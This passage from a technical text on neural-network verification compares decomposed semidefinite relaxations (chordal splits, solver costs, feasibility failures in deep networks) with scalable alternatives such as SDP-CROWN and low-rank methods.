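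It is unclear how much accuracy this split would lose on trained networks. The experiments of Brown and colleagues can't be used to measure this loss, because they use networks with one hidden layer, which have only one block. Zhang and colleagues work with the relaxation on the full matrix.

### Why wide layers defeat the split

Splitting a relaxation with wide, fully connected layers preserves the bound, but the gain in speed is limited whichever blocks are chosen. Suppose two such layers have m and n neurons. If a chordal extension left a pair of neurons unjoined in each layer, those four neurons would form a cycle without a chord. So all the neurons in at least one of the layers must be adjacent to one another. Together with the constant and any neuron from the other layer, they form a clique with at least min(m, n) + 2 vertices. For two layers of 1,024 neurons, some block must have at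 least 1,026 rows.

The limit depends on the narrower layer, so a large input alone isn't a problem. In the MNIST network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, joining all the neurons of the first hidden layer to one another gives one block of side 66 for each pixel and each neuron of the second hidden layer. This split is lossless, but it has 848 blocks and about 1.8 million overlap equations, so a practical split would use fewer, larger blocks.

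Lan et al. and Batten et al. designed their methods for fully connected feedforward networks. We can also apply the checklist to other architectures, but the block sizes that follow are calculations, not results from a tested verifier.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds the values of an earlier layer to the input of a later one, as in

xₖ₊₂ = max(Wxₖ₊₁ + b + xₖ, 0).

With a skip connection from xₖ to xₖ₊₂, the ReLU equation for xₖ₊₂ multiplies it by both xₖ₊₁ and xₖ. The ordinary blocks cover only two adjacent layers, so they have no entry for the product of xₖ₊₂ and xₖ. The direct solution is a block on {1, xₖ, xₖ₊₁, xₖ₊₂}, which has 301 rows for layers of 100 neurons, compared with 201 without the skip. If the next skip starts at xₖ₊₂, neighbouring blocks share only that layer, so depth still causes no difficulty. The larger blocks make the relaxation slower to solve but do not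 change the bound.

The running-sum idea can reduce the blocks to 201 rows again. Let z = Wxₖ₊₁ + b + xₖ, with one block on {1, xₖ, xₖ₊₁} and another on {1, z, xₖ₊₂}. The overlap constraints make the moments of z in the second block match those calculated from the first. This is lossless for the basic ReLU constraints and triangle cuts, but neither block has an entry for an RLT cut that multiplies xₖ by xₖ₊₂.

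A longer skip enlarges more blocks, because every block between its two ends has to include the earlier layer or some summary of it. A skip from layer 1 to layer 6 has the same effect as the distant product above. Overlapping skips add further layers to the same blocks. If every layer feeds into all later ones, the graph of layers is complete, and splitting by layers produces no smaller blocks.

### Convolutions

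In a convolutional layer, each neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer. Splitting by layers is still lossless, but it does not use this locality. For a 28 × 28 image and two convolutional layers of the same size, it gives two blocks of side 1,569.

Grouping by image column works better. With 3 × 3 windows, a neuron in one column depends only on that column and its two neighbours in the previous layer. We can therefore group each input column with the same column of both hidden layers. These groups form a chain, as layers do in a fully connected network. This gives 27 blocks of side 169, and the bound stays the same. A ReLU equation may use entries from two neighbouring blocks, which the checklist allows.

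Each additional layer now adds 56 rows to every block, so the blocks grow with depth. A fully connected layer after the convolutions also adds all its neurons to every block, because each neuron depends on the whole image.

Most convolutional layers have many channels, with one neuron per channel at each position. With 16 channels in both hidden layers, the column blocks grow to 1,849 rows. This is far fewer than the 25,089 rows of the larger layer block, but still too many for most general-purpose solvers.

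### Attention layers

An attention layer takes a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector. It scores every pair of tokens by multiplying their vectors through a weight matrix. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and each output is a weighted average of transformed token vectors.

Attention scores multiply every coordinate of each token by every coordinate of every other token, so all the inputs to the layer are adjacent in the sparsity graph and must share one block. For a short sequence of 16 tokens with 64 numbers each, that block has at least 1,025 rows, and doubling the sequence length roughly doubles the number of rows. Grouping inputs by position, which helps with convolutions, doesn't help here because distant tokens interact directly.

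Attention can also weaken the bound before the program is split. Softmax uses exponentials and division, which quadratic constraints can't describe exactly, so a verifier must enclose it between simpler functions. The weighted average then multiplies these approximate weights by the token vectors, which requires more matrix entries. Keeping only the blocks for nearby tokens would make the program smaller but leave out products that the layer computes.

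## What the split costs and saves inside a solver

So far, block size has been a rough measure of how hard a program is to solve. It doesn't account for the overlap equations, which take up much of an interior-point solver's time, and it doesn't predict whether the solver will converge.

### One interior-point step

An interior-point method solves the primal and dual programs together. It keeps the primal matrix X and the dual matrix Z positive definite and moves them towards satisfying XZ = μI, where μ is a positive number that it gradually lowers. When X and Z are feasible and satisfy this equation exactly, the two objective values differ by nμ, so lowering μ narrows the gap. Zheng and colleagues note that convergence often takes only tens of steps.

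Each step applies Newton's method to the constraints and the equation XZ = μI. Eliminating the changes in X and Z leaves a linear system for the changes in the m multipliers. In one common version, the matrix of this system has the entries

Hₖₗ = ⟨Aₖ, X Aₗ Z⁻¹⟩.

The solver's work therefore has two parts. Factorising X and Z takes time proportional to n³, or to the sum of the cubed block sides if the program has several blocks. The time to build and factorise H depends mainly on the number of constraints, m, and the factorisation alone grows like m³ if H has few zeros. Memory use grows like n² + m². Splitting makes the blocks smaller but increases m.

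### Two networks by the cubic rule

On the small MNIST network, the layer split replaces a matrix of side 913 with blocks of sides 849 and 129. The cubes of the two block sides add up to 614 million, compared with 761 million for the original matrix, so the split saves only about 19% when counting the blocks alone.

Splitting helps a deep, narrow network much more. Simulating three time steps with Cart40, a cart-pole network from Xue and colleagues, takes four inputs and 12 hidden layers of 40 neurons each, so the DeepSDP matrix has side 485, counting the constant. Chordal-DeepSDP replaces this matrix with one block of side 85 and ten of side 121, which cuts the sum of the cubed side lengths by a factor of about 6.

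The second split, Chordal-DeepSDP-2, replaces each middle block of 121 rows with two blocks of 81 and 41 rows. The first and last blocks stay whole, although we could divide the last one along the chain into two blocks of 81. Even without that, the sum of cubes is about 15 times smaller than for the undivided matrix.

### The equations that the split adds

On the small MNIST network, the layer split adds the 2,144 overlap equations counted earlier (65 · 66/2 = 2,145 shared entries, less the constant 1) and a second normalisation. This raises the number of constraints from 1,233 to 3,378. If H is dense, the cube of its side rises from about 1.9 billion to 38.5 billion, while the smaller blocks save 147 million by the same kind of count. These figures leave out constant factors and the time to build H, but the general formula n³m + n²m² + m³ also rises. Taken literally, these counts imply that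 splitting this network by layer should make it slower to solve.

A better split would divide the pixels into groups and give each group a block with the constant and the whole first hidden layer. The extreme version is the earlier split into 848 blocks of side 66. The table shows some splits in between, all of which leave the bound unchanged. The second hidden layer has one block of side 129 in every row except the last.

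| Split | Largest side | Sum of cubed sides | Overlap equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 913 | 761 million | 0 |
| Two layer blocks | 849 | 614 million | 2,144 |
| 2 groups of 392 pixels | 457 | 193 million | 4,288 |
| 8 groups of 98 pixels | 163 | 37 million | 17,152 |
| 28 groups of 28 pixels | 129 | 25 million | 60,032 |
| 848 single-row groups | 66 | 244 million | 1,815,968 |

As the split gets finer, the sum of cubes first falls and then rises, because every block repeats the same 65 rows. The number of overlap equations rises throughout. The finest split is therefore a poor choice by both measures, even though it has the smallest blocks.

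How much computation the equations add also depends on how they connect the blocks. An entry of H can be nonzero only if its two constraints involve a common block. If the blocks form a chain, for example, the equations between blocks 1 and 2 share a block with those between 2 and 3, but not with those between 3 and 4. H then has nonzero entries only near its diagonal, and a solver that exploits this can factorise it quickly.

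If all the other blocks instead attach to one central block, every overlap equation involves that block, and the overlap part of H is completely dense. The single-row split can use either arrangement, since all its blocks share the same 65 rows. Storing the overlap part of H in double precision would take about 26 terabytes with a central block, compared with tens of gigabytes with a chain.

### Choosing the blocks with software

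Clique merging starts from small cliques and recombines some of them. One simple rule is to merge two blocks when the cube of the merged block's side is smaller than the sum of the cubes of the two original sides. Two single-pixel blocks of side 66 easily meet this condition, because the merged block has side 67. Merging two layer blocks of side 201 that share 100 neurons and the constant would create a block of side 301 and raise the total from 16.2 million to 27.3 million, so they stay separate.

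But merging those layer blocks also removes 5,150 overlap equations, which may save an interior-point solver more time than the larger block adds. The cubic test is more appropriate for a first-order solver, which takes many quick steps instead of a few slow ones. Zheng and colleagues explain that such a solver can process each block separately with an eigenvalue decomposition, which takes time cubic in the block's side. COSMO, a Julia package, is a solver of this type, and its developers also proposed the clique-merging strategy mentioned earlier.

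CHOMPACK does the same kind of conversion as SparseCoLO for interior-point solvers. It can also fill in the missing matrix entries afterwards, using either the largest-determinant or the lowest-rank completion. Users need the lowest-rank completion to check whether a relaxation is exact.

*Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Guaranteed Near-Linear Time Complexity* (Zhang and Lavaei, 2017) addresses the dense part of H with dualised clique-tree conversion, which splits the program as usual and then gives the solver the dual of the result. The linear system now has one unknown per matrix entry, grouped by block, and the overlap equations connect two groups only if their blocks are neighbours in the clique tree. The solver can eliminate the groups from the leaves of the tree inwards without creating new connections.

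For two classes of sparse programs, Zhang and Lavaei prove that each step takes time and memory proportional to n, and that the total time to reach a fixed accuracy grows no faster than n¹·⁵. These classes include relaxations of graph-cutting problems and of power-flow problems in electricity networks. They tested matrices as large as 13,659 × 13,659.

Two features of neural networks cause difficulties. First, each group of unknowns is dense. A block of side 201 has 20,301 distinct entries, so its part of the system alone takes 3.3 gigabytes. Second, the ReLU equation for a first-layer neuron adds up contributions from every pixel. If the pixels are in separate blocks, this equation connects all those blocks, and a solver has to handle it separately from the tree.

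A nonsymmetric interior-point method also uses the sparsity but adds no equations, so the number of constraints stays at m. It works directly with the sparse matrix Z and the set of partly specified matrices that have a positive semidefinite completion. It needs log det Z and its derivatives, which it can calculate on a chordal graph from a Cholesky factorisation that creates no new nonzero entries. However, the method loses the symmetry between primal and dual that standard solvers rely on. Zheng and colleagues list a solver of this type, SMCP, which was about ten times faster than standard solvers on benchmark graph-cutting problems.

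### Times with and without sparsity

A control problem in the same survey gives some idea of how far to trust the cubic rule. A central system with 10 variables connects to many independent systems of the same size, and MOSEK must find a matrix that proves the whole network stable. The large LMI splits into 20 × 20 blocks. Zheng and colleagues used SparseCoLO for the split and measured the times, in seconds, on a laptop.

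| Systems | Side of the LMI | Undivided | Split | Measured speed-up | Speed-up by the cubic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 2 | 14 |
| 50 | 500 | 14.92 | 0.90 | 17 | 319 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 86.09 | 1.21 | 71 | 1,263 |
| 200 | 2,000 | 498.49 | 3.55 | 140 | 5,025 |

The gain grows with the network, as the rule predicts, but at 200 systems it is only 1/36 of the predicted gain. Once the blocks are small, the solver spends most of its remaining time on work that splitting doesn't reduce, such as the linear system and fixed overheads. This test case is also close to the best case for splitting, because its blocks are tiny and each overlap has only 55 shared entries.

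By the cubic rule, the layer blocks can't explain the hundredfold speed-up that Zheng and colleagues report for the small MNIST network, but dividing the pixels might. If half the neurons in each hidden layer are inactive and pruned, dividing the pixels into 49 groups of 16 gives 49 blocks of side 49 and one of side 65. The sum of the cubed sides is then about 126 times smaller than for the original matrix. This makes it more plausible that SparseCoLO divided the pixels, as suggested earlier, but it is still a guess.

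### When dualising beats splitting

Xue and colleagues often made DeepSDP ten times faster by giving it to the solver in its dual form, without splitting it into blocks. Without dualisation, DeepSDP sometimes ran out of memory on Cart40 with only three time steps. In tests of up to 30 time steps, dualised DeepSDP was consistently more than three times as fast as Chordal-DeepSDP. It was also faster than Chordal-DeepSDP-2 on sufficiently shallow networks, although Chordal-DeepSDP-2 scaled best with depth.

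They call the speed-up surprising, because MOSEK solves the primal and dual together whichever one it receives, and they suspect its internal heuristics are the cause. The number of equations suggests a simpler explanation. In the standard primal form, a solver handles an LMI by introducing a new matrix variable and setting each entry equal to the corresponding entry of the LMI. For a matrix of side 485, this takes 117,855 equations, and a dense H with one row per equation would fill 111 GB, not counting the solver's working copies. The dual form has one equation per multiplier. DeepSDP has about four multipliers per neuron in these tests, or roughly 2,000 in total, so H fits in 32 MB.

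Chordal-DeepSDP needs an equation for every entry that its blocks cover, or 44,255 here. Splitting therefore reduces the number of equations by a factor of less than three, while dualising reduces it by a factor of about 60. Given these counts, it is unsurprising that the undivided program does better at moderate depth. However, the undivided program's matrix and dense H grow with depth, while the blocks of Chordal-DeepSDP-2 stay the same size.

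When a paper compares a split program with an undivided one written in its slower form, the published speed-up reflects the choice of form as well as the split. A fair comparison for an LMI uses the faster of its two forms as the baseline.

### Programs with almost no interior

Neither splitting nor dualising helps if the solver fails to converge. An interior-point method needs feasible matrices that are positive definite, and Ueda and colleagues found that the lifted program for a deep network has hardly any. They measured this by solving an auxiliary program for the largest λ such that some feasible P has all its eigenvalues at or above λ. If this λ is positive, the lifted program is strictly feasible.

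They trained ReLU networks with 20 neurons per layer on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, and shrank the images to 5 by 5 pixels. This made it practical to run a solver with 512-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than the usual 64 bits. They tested 50 problems per collection at each depth. With 2 hidden layers on MNIST, the average λ was 2.1 × 10⁻⁵. It fell by a factor of 12 to 23 with every two added layers and reached 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ at 8 layers. The solver finished only 18% of the problems at 10 layers and none at 16 layers.

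A second experiment tested the verifiers themselves on full-size MNIST images, using the double-precision solver SDPA. Each network depth had 50 problems, from five networks and ten images. A problem counted as solved if its primal and dual values came within 10⁻⁶ of each other.

| Hidden layers | LayerSDP | Original SDP | ReLU equations loosened by 0.01 | Intermediate bounds removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
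| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 | 82% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2% | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 0% | 78% | 100% |
| 16 | 0% | 0% | 24% | 66% |

These networks are narrow, with at most 320 hidden neurons, so size alone is not the obstacle. Rescaling the program barely helped. A standard method and a newly designed one each solved only 8% of the problems at 10 layers.

The split program is strictly feasible exactly when the undivided one is, so splitting can't restore a missing interior. If the undivided program has a positive definite solution, all of that solution's blocks are positive definite. Conversely, positive definite blocks on a chordal graph always have a positive definite completion.

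### Why the interior shrinks

Ueda and colleagues offer two causes. The first is inactive neurons. If the program contains an upper bound of 0 for a neuron, that neuron's diagonal entry must be 0, so the matrix can't be positive definite. They remove such neurons beforehand, but argue that inactive neurons that the preliminary bounds miss will cause the same problem. Their proof doesn't cover these, because an undetected neuron has a positive upper bound in the program. In the earlier example with r = max(p + q − 1, 0), r is always 0, yet LayerSDP allows its mean to reach 0.207.

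The other cause is small weights. The paper proves that λ can't exceed a certain multiple of the squared length of any neuron's weight vector, with the bias included. A single neuron with tiny weights therefore makes λ tiny. But the multiple usually grows from layer to layer, so this bound doesn't explain why λ falls steadily with depth. One of the failed rescalings enlarged these small weights, which also suggests that they are not the main cause.

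The interior may not disappear completely. Averaging vvᵀ over many permitted inputs gives a feasible P for the original SDP. This P is positive definite unless some fixed weighted sum of the constant and the neuron values is zero for every input. If every neuron also switches on for some inputs and off for others, P satisfies the inequalities strictly as well. A network that meets both conditions has an interior at any depth, though it may be extremely thin. When Ueda and colleagues removed the ReLU equations, the average λ at 16 layers was still positive, but at 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ it was indistinguishable from zero for a solver that works with about 16 digits.

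LayerSDP has the additional difficulty that a strictly active neuron leaves the program with no strictly feasible point. The triangle cut requires the neuron's mean output to be at most its mean pre-activation, and the ReLU constraint requires it to be at least that, so the two must be equal. This may be why LayerSDP failed somewhat earlier than the original SDP. Replacing the neuron's ReLU constraints with a single equation would remove the difficulty.

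Such a replacement is a simple case of facial reduction, which rewrites a program that has no interior as an equivalent, smaller program that has one. The general procedure requires solving more SDPs, which have their own numerical problems, and Ueda and colleagues left it for future work.

In theory, the primal and dual values still agree in these programs. The neuron bounds keep P bounded, and large enough multipliers on those bounds make Z positive definite, so the dual always has an interior. However, there may be no finite multipliers that reach the optimal value. The solver then keeps increasing the multipliers, and rounding errors grow with them.

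### What removing the bounds costs

The simplest and most successful remedy drops the constraints P[x²] ≤ (l + u)P[x] − lu for all hidden neurons and keeps them for the input. The original SDP failed to solve 144 of 350 problems, and this remedy solved 127 of those 144.

The resulting bound is still safe, but it can be looser. In the example with r, let S again be the sum of the second moments of p and q, and M the sum of their means. Without the bounds on p and q, we lose the inequality S ≤ M. What remains is |p + q|² ≤ 2S − S² ≤ 1, and the sphere argument then limits the mean of r to

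½(M − 1 + √(2 − 2M)).

This reaches its maximum of 0.25 at M = 1/2. The bound on the margin 0.3 − r falls from 0.093 to 0.05, which is still just enough to prove robustness here.

Ueda and colleagues report no major loss relative to LayerSDP when they leave out the bounds, and conclude that the bounds do more harm than good. But their comparison averages only the problems that every method solved, and LayerSDP solved almost none beyond 8 layers, so it can't show what happens in the deep networks where leaving out the bounds is needed. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the SDP failed on more than 90% of images without the bounds. The two results measure different things on different networks, and a small change in the average bound can still move many margins below zero. A cautious verifier could try the program with the bounds first and drop them only if the solver fails.

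### A rigorous bound from an inexact solution

Solvers stop when the constraints hold approximately. Ueda and colleagues chose SDPA partly because they had seen MOSEK violate equality constraints by around 10⁻⁵, and because one of its settings allows slightly negative eigenvalues. The optimal value a solver reports is therefore not a rigorous bound, but we can get one by correcting the dual solution.

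Take the multipliers y that the solver returns. Some belong to inequalities and must have a particular sign, so set any with the wrong sign to zero. Then recompute Z = C − Σ yₖAₖ. If Z is positive semidefinite, Σ bₖyₖ is a valid lower bound on the margin. If its smallest eigenvalue is −δ, consider any real run of the network, with v containing the constant and all the neuron values. The run satisfies the constraints exactly, so

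margin ≥ Σ bₖyₖ + vᵀZv ≥ Σ bₖyₖ − δ‖v‖².

The preliminary bounds limit the size of every neuron value, and therefore ‖v‖². For the small MNIST network, if pixels lie between 0 and 1 and hidden neurons between 0 and 5, ‖v‖² is at most 1 + 784 + 128 · 25 = 3,985. An error of δ = 10⁻⁸ then lowers the bound by only about 0.00004, and an error of 10⁻⁶ lowers it by about 0.004.

The two-neuron DeepSDP proof that x₂ ≤ 1 shows the correction at work. Its exact multipliers are all 1. If a solver returns 0.99 for the second neuron instead, −Z has a smallest eigenvalue of about −0.000025, and the proof fails as it stands. All four entries of v have size at most 1, so ‖v‖² ≤ 4 and 2(x₂ − 1) ≤ 0.0001. The corrected conclusion is x₂ ≤ 1.00005. (Interval arithmetic gives x₂ ≤ 1 directly in this tiny case, but the same correction applies to any DeepSDP proof.)

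In a split program, the blocks must also add up to Z, but a solver satisfies this equation only approximately. We can make the sum exact by adding the discrepancy in each entry to any one block that contains it. Each block k then has its own error δₖ, and the total correction is the sum of δₖ‖vₖ‖² over the blocks, where vₖ is the part of v in that block. Checking many small blocks takes less time than checking one large matrix. To rule out rounding errors in the check, we can run a Cholesky factorisation of each block plus δₖI in interval arithmetic. If it succeeds, the block's smallest eigenvalue is at least −δₖ.

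The correction works even if the solver hasn't converged or the primal solution is inaccurate. Any multipliers give a valid proof if the corrected bound is positive. The solver may therefore have produced usable proofs for some of the problems that Ueda and colleagues count as unsolved, because a gap above 10⁻⁶ hardly matters when the margin bound is 0.1. Very large multipliers can still cause the proof to fail, because they make the entries of Z and their rounding errors large, and the correction can then exceed the margin.

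## How the decomposed programs compare with other scalable verifiers

Splitting makes the matrices smaller but keeps the interior-point method. Other verifiers avoid that method by searching the dual with gradient steps that need little computation, replacing the lifted matrix with a thin factor, or using a semidefinite argument only to derive better linear bounds.

### Gradient steps on an eigenvalue bound

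We earlier corrected an inexact dual solution by subtracting δ‖v‖², where −δ is the smallest eigenvalue of Z. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, in effect make the corrected bound itself the objective. They rescale every neuron value to lie between −1 and 1, so with N values (pixels included) ‖v‖² is at most N + 1. In the notation used so far, any multipliers y with the right signs and any nonnegative numbers κᵢ then give

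margin ≥ Σ bₖyₖ − Σ κᵢ − (N + 1)δ,

where −δ is now the smallest eigenvalue of Z + diag(κ), or 0 if that matrix is positive semidefinite. The κᵢ make the correction cheaper. Suppose N + 1 = 1,000 and Z is zero except for one diagonal entry of −1. Without κ the correction is 1,000, but setting the matching κᵢ to 1 reduces it to 1.

Only sign constraints remain, so each step moves y and κ along a gradient and resets any entry with the wrong sign to zero. Every iterate gives a bound, and the search can stop as soon as a bound is positive.

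The gradient requires an eigenvector of Z + diag(κ), which an iterative method can find using only matrix–vector products. Each product takes a forward and a backward pass through the network, so the software never stores the matrix, and memory grows linearly with N. This exploits the same sparsity as the layer split but doesn't require a chordal graph, so skip connections and convolutions don't create large blocks.

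Dathathri and colleagues contrast this with interior-point methods, whose running time they give as n⁶ and memory as n⁴. Those figures fit a program whose number of constraints grows like n². The layered programs start with a number of constraints proportional to n, so the earlier formula gives n⁴ for the time of one step.

On an adversarially trained convolutional network for MNIST, the method achieved 88% verified accuracy at a per-pixel radius of 0.1, compared with 1% for a linear relaxation. On a network with the same architecture and training for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, it achieved 40% at a radius of 2/255, compared with 6% for the linear relaxation. The method's dual has the same optimal value as the original SDP, so full convergence would give the same bound as a lossless split without triangle cuts.

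The drawback is that convergence can be slow and depends on the step sizes. If the relaxation is loose, every optimal P has rank at least two, and the smallest eigenvalue then occurs at least twice at the dual optimum. The bound has a kink there, and a step that raises one eigenvalue can lower another. For example, a matrix with eigenvalues t and −t has smallest eigenvalue −|t|, which is largest at t = 0. Gradient steps of fixed length 0.1 that start at t = 0.05 alternate between 0.05 and −0.05 forever. Shorter steps get closer to the optimum but take longer, so the result depends on how the user shrinks them. In the general theory of such methods, halving the error can take four times as many steps. Dathathri and colleagues used a plain subgradient method and suggested that other first-order methods might converge faster or more reliably.

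Iterative eigenvector methods also approach the smallest eigenvalue from above, so they can underestimate δ. A rigorous proof therefore needs a final check, such as the interval Cholesky factorisation described earlier.

### A thin factor in place of the matrix

Low-rank factorisation, or the Burer–Monteiro method, replaces the matrix P in the primal problem with YYᵀ, where Y has as many rows as P but only r columns. YYᵀ is always positive semidefinite, so the solver can drop the semidefinite constraint. For the small MNIST network, Y has 1,826 entries when r = 2, compared with 417,241 distinct entries in P.

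The factorised problem is not convex. With r = 1, Y is the vector v, and the solver is searching for an adversarial example, with all the local minima of that search. Extra columns can remove some of these minima, but a remaining one may still lie above the minimum of the SDP, in which case its value is not a safe lower bound. Every iterate of the gradient method is a dual solution, so it always gives a valid lower bound.

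The solver therefore has to certify the result afterwards. It takes the multipliers at its solution, forms the dual matrix S = C − Σ yₖAₖ, and checks whether S is positive semidefinite. If it is, the solution is globally optimal. If S has a negative eigenvalue, the solver uses the corresponding eigenvector to add a column to Y and continues the search at the higher rank.

Chiu and Zhang applied this to the original SDP in their 2023 paper *Tight certification of adversarially trained neural networks via nonconvex low-rank semidefinite relaxations*. Zhang and colleagues note that the multipliers in that case are unique if no pre-activation is exactly zero, so testing S once is enough. A solver can run this test with a sparse Cholesky factorisation because S has the layered sparsity pattern.

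The doubly nonnegative relaxation is harder to certify because many of its nonnegativity constraints are active at once. Consider minimising 2P₁₂ + P₂₂ with P₁₁ = 1 and no negative entries. The minimum is 0, at Y = (1, 0). If t ≥ 0 is the multiplier for P₂₂ ≥ 0, the dual matrix at this point is

| | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 − t |

Every t satisfies the first-order conditions because P₂₂ is the square of an entry of Y, so its derivative with respect to that entry is zero when the entry is zero. If a solver returns t = 2, the test fails even though the solution is optimal. The same solution can be certified with t = 0.

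Zhang and colleagues therefore search all valid multipliers for those that maximise the smallest eigenvalue of S. This search is itself an SDP of the same dimension as the relaxation that the factorisation was meant to avoid. They solved it with an interior-point method, which they describe as a way to validate the idea. An exact solution isn't needed, because any multipliers that make S positive semidefinite are enough, so the search can stop early. They leave a scalable version to future work.

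Besides the network with 10 hidden neurons, the experiments covered small random networks of varying width and depth, with 100 networks per configuration. The rank-two method recovered the global optimum of the relaxation in 84% to 100% of queries. The certificate never accepted a suboptimal solution. In 0.075% of queries, the certificate search timed out before confirming a bound that matched the exact answer.

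Their timing test is less informative about practical verification. It uses networks with k inputs, k hidden layers of k neurons and k outputs, with all weights equal to 1 and only one permitted input vector. The interior-point solver ran out of memory at k = 11, where the matrix has only about 300 rows but there are about 45,000 nonnegativity constraints. The factorised solver scaled much better, although it was slower on the smallest networks. But the paper describes starting the factorised solver from the network's values at the midpoint of the input set, which is already the solution when only one input vector is permitted.

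Even when a certificate fails, any multipliers with the right signs still give a bound after the eigenvalue correction, as long as the entries of v are bounded. It is still unknown how useful that bound would be for the doubly nonnegative relaxation.

### One extra parameter per layer

SDP-CROWN, from Chiu and colleagues, builds on bound propagation, which starts with a linear function of the network's output and works back to the input. At each layer, bound propagation replaces cᵀReLU(z) with a linear lower bound gᵀz + h. α-CROWN, a widely used version of bound propagation, derives g and h from the triangle relaxation, with adjustable slopes.

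Those triangles need an interval for each neuron. If z lies in a Euclidean ball of radius ρ, the intervals form a box around the ball. In n dimensions, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. The linear bound has to hold at those corners even though z can't reach them.

SDP-CROWN keeps the slope g but finds a better offset h for the ball. Let ẑ be its centre. For every z in the ball and every λ > 0,

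cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz ≥ cᵀReLU(z) − gᵀz + (λ/2)(‖z − ẑ‖² − ρ²),

because the added term is never positive. The right-hand side is a sum of separate functions of the neurons, so we can minimise it one neuron at a time. For zᵢ ≥ 0, neuron i contributes (cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ)zᵢ + λzᵢ²/2. For zᵢ ≤ 0, it contributes (gᵢ + λẑᵢ)|zᵢ| + λzᵢ²/2. The smaller of the two minima is −φᵢ²/(2λ), where

φᵢ = min(cᵢ − gᵢ − λẑᵢ, gᵢ + λẑᵢ, 0).

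Adding these up gives the offset

h = −½(λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ).

Any λ > 0 gives a valid offset, and the solver adjusts λ to maximize the final bound. The layer has no other new parameter, so λ alone represents how the ball couples the neurons.

For example, take two neurons in the unit ball around 0, with c = (−1, −1) and g = (−½, −½). Then φ = (−½, −½), and the best λ gives h = −1/√2. In other words,

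ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) ≤ ½(z₁ + z₂) + 0.71.

Ordinary bound propagation has 1 in place of 0.71. The largest value of the left-hand side on the ball is √2, and the new bound attains it. Chiu and colleagues prove that, for any ball centred at 0, the new offset is the best possible for the given slope and improves on the old one by at most a factor of √n.

SDP-CROWN derives its formula from an SDP using the decomposition theorem. With u = ReLU(z) and w = u − z, the one-layer problem needs only a 3 by 3 block on {1, uᵢ, wᵢ} for each neuron. The blocks share only the constant. The entry for uᵢwᵢ is zero, so the paper uses a result from Vandenberghe and Andersen to write each block as a sum of two 2 by 2 blocks that divide the entry for the constant between them. This is the earlier example of three vertices in a row, with the constant in the middle. SDP-CROWN therefore contains a lossless chordal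 split, with blocks so small that a formula can replace the solver.

The method leaves out the relation between layers. Each later layer gets its own ball, whose radius in the basic version is the previous layer's radius times the spectral norm of the weight matrix. These balls grow quickly unless the spectral norms are small.

### SDP-CROWN on the same networks as its rivals

Chiu and colleagues retrained all their test networks to have a small Lipschitz bound. This keeps the balls small but lowers ordinary accuracy, to 79% for the fully connected MNIST network. The table shows verified accuracy on the first 200 test images under Euclidean perturbations. GCP-CROWN combines bound propagation with cutting planes and branch-and-bound. The low-rank column gives results for an SDP verifier based on Chiu and Zhang's method. Times are per image, except for LipSDP, which computes one Lipschitz bound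 and uses it for every image.

| Network | Neurons | Radius | Upper limit from attack | SDP-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | LipSDP | Low-rank SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 994 | 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 30.5% (62 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
| ConvSmall, MNIST | 5,598 | 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 78.5% (0.9 h) | too slow |
| CNN-C, CIFAR-10 | 5,650 | 24/255 | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 35.5% (96 s) | 38.5% (1 h) | too slow |
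| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10 | 65,546 | 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (286 s) | too slow | too slow |

On the largest network, plain α-CROWN verified 2.5% of inputs. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms verified 47.5% in about a second, so the retraining alone makes much of the robustness easy to prove.

According to its abstract, SDP-CROWN approaches the tightness of computationally intensive SDP methods. However, on the only network where an SDP verifier for individual images finished, SDP-CROWN was about 20 percentage points behind that verifier.

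These tests include no decomposed SDP, but they allow an indirect comparison because a lossless split leaves the bound unchanged. If Chiu and colleagues ran the LipSDP-Neuron version, Chordal-LipSDP at τ = 0 would verify the same 30.5%, 78.5% and 38.5%. SDP-CROWN verifies 2 to 4 percentage points more on each of the three networks. On the MLP, it takes about 500 seconds in total (2.5 seconds for each of 200 images), compared with 62 seconds for LipSDP.

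The layer split is impractical for ConvLarge, whose first two convolutional layers have 32,768 and 8,192 neurons. Their block would have 40,961 rows, and storing one such matrix would take about 13 gigabytes.

### Keeping the shape of the layer

A ball is a poor description of a layer in an ordinary network, because multiplying a ball by a weight matrix gives a tilted ellipsoid that may be long in some directions and very thin in others. SDP-CROWN can also use ellipsoids, but only those aligned with the coordinate axes. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the equation z = Wx + b together with an ellipsoid for x, which describes the possible pre-activations of the first layer exactly. It also lets the solver choose the slope g freely instead of taking it from α-CROWN.

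The price is a semidefinite condition on a dense matrix. If D is the diagonal matrix of the ellipsoid's half-widths and Λ is a diagonal matrix of multipliers, the basic condition is

σI ⪰ M, with M = DWᵀΛWD,

and a smaller σ gives a tighter bound. The older method in effect required σ to be at least the largest multiplier times the squared spectral norm of WD. The new one requires, for some positive scaling numbers lᵢ,

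σ ≥ Mᵢᵢ + Σ (lⱼ/lᵢ)|Mᵢⱼ| for every i,

where the sum runs over j ≠ i. This makes σI − M scaled diagonally dominant, which implies that it is positive semidefinite.

If D is the identity, W is diagonal with entries 1 and 3, and the multipliers are 9 and 1, then M is 9 times the identity. The exact condition and the new one both allow σ = 9, but the old one requires σ = 81. The new condition isn't always exact. For example, if M is a 3 by 3 matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −½ elsewhere, its largest eigenvalue is 1.5, but diagonal dominance requires σ = 2.

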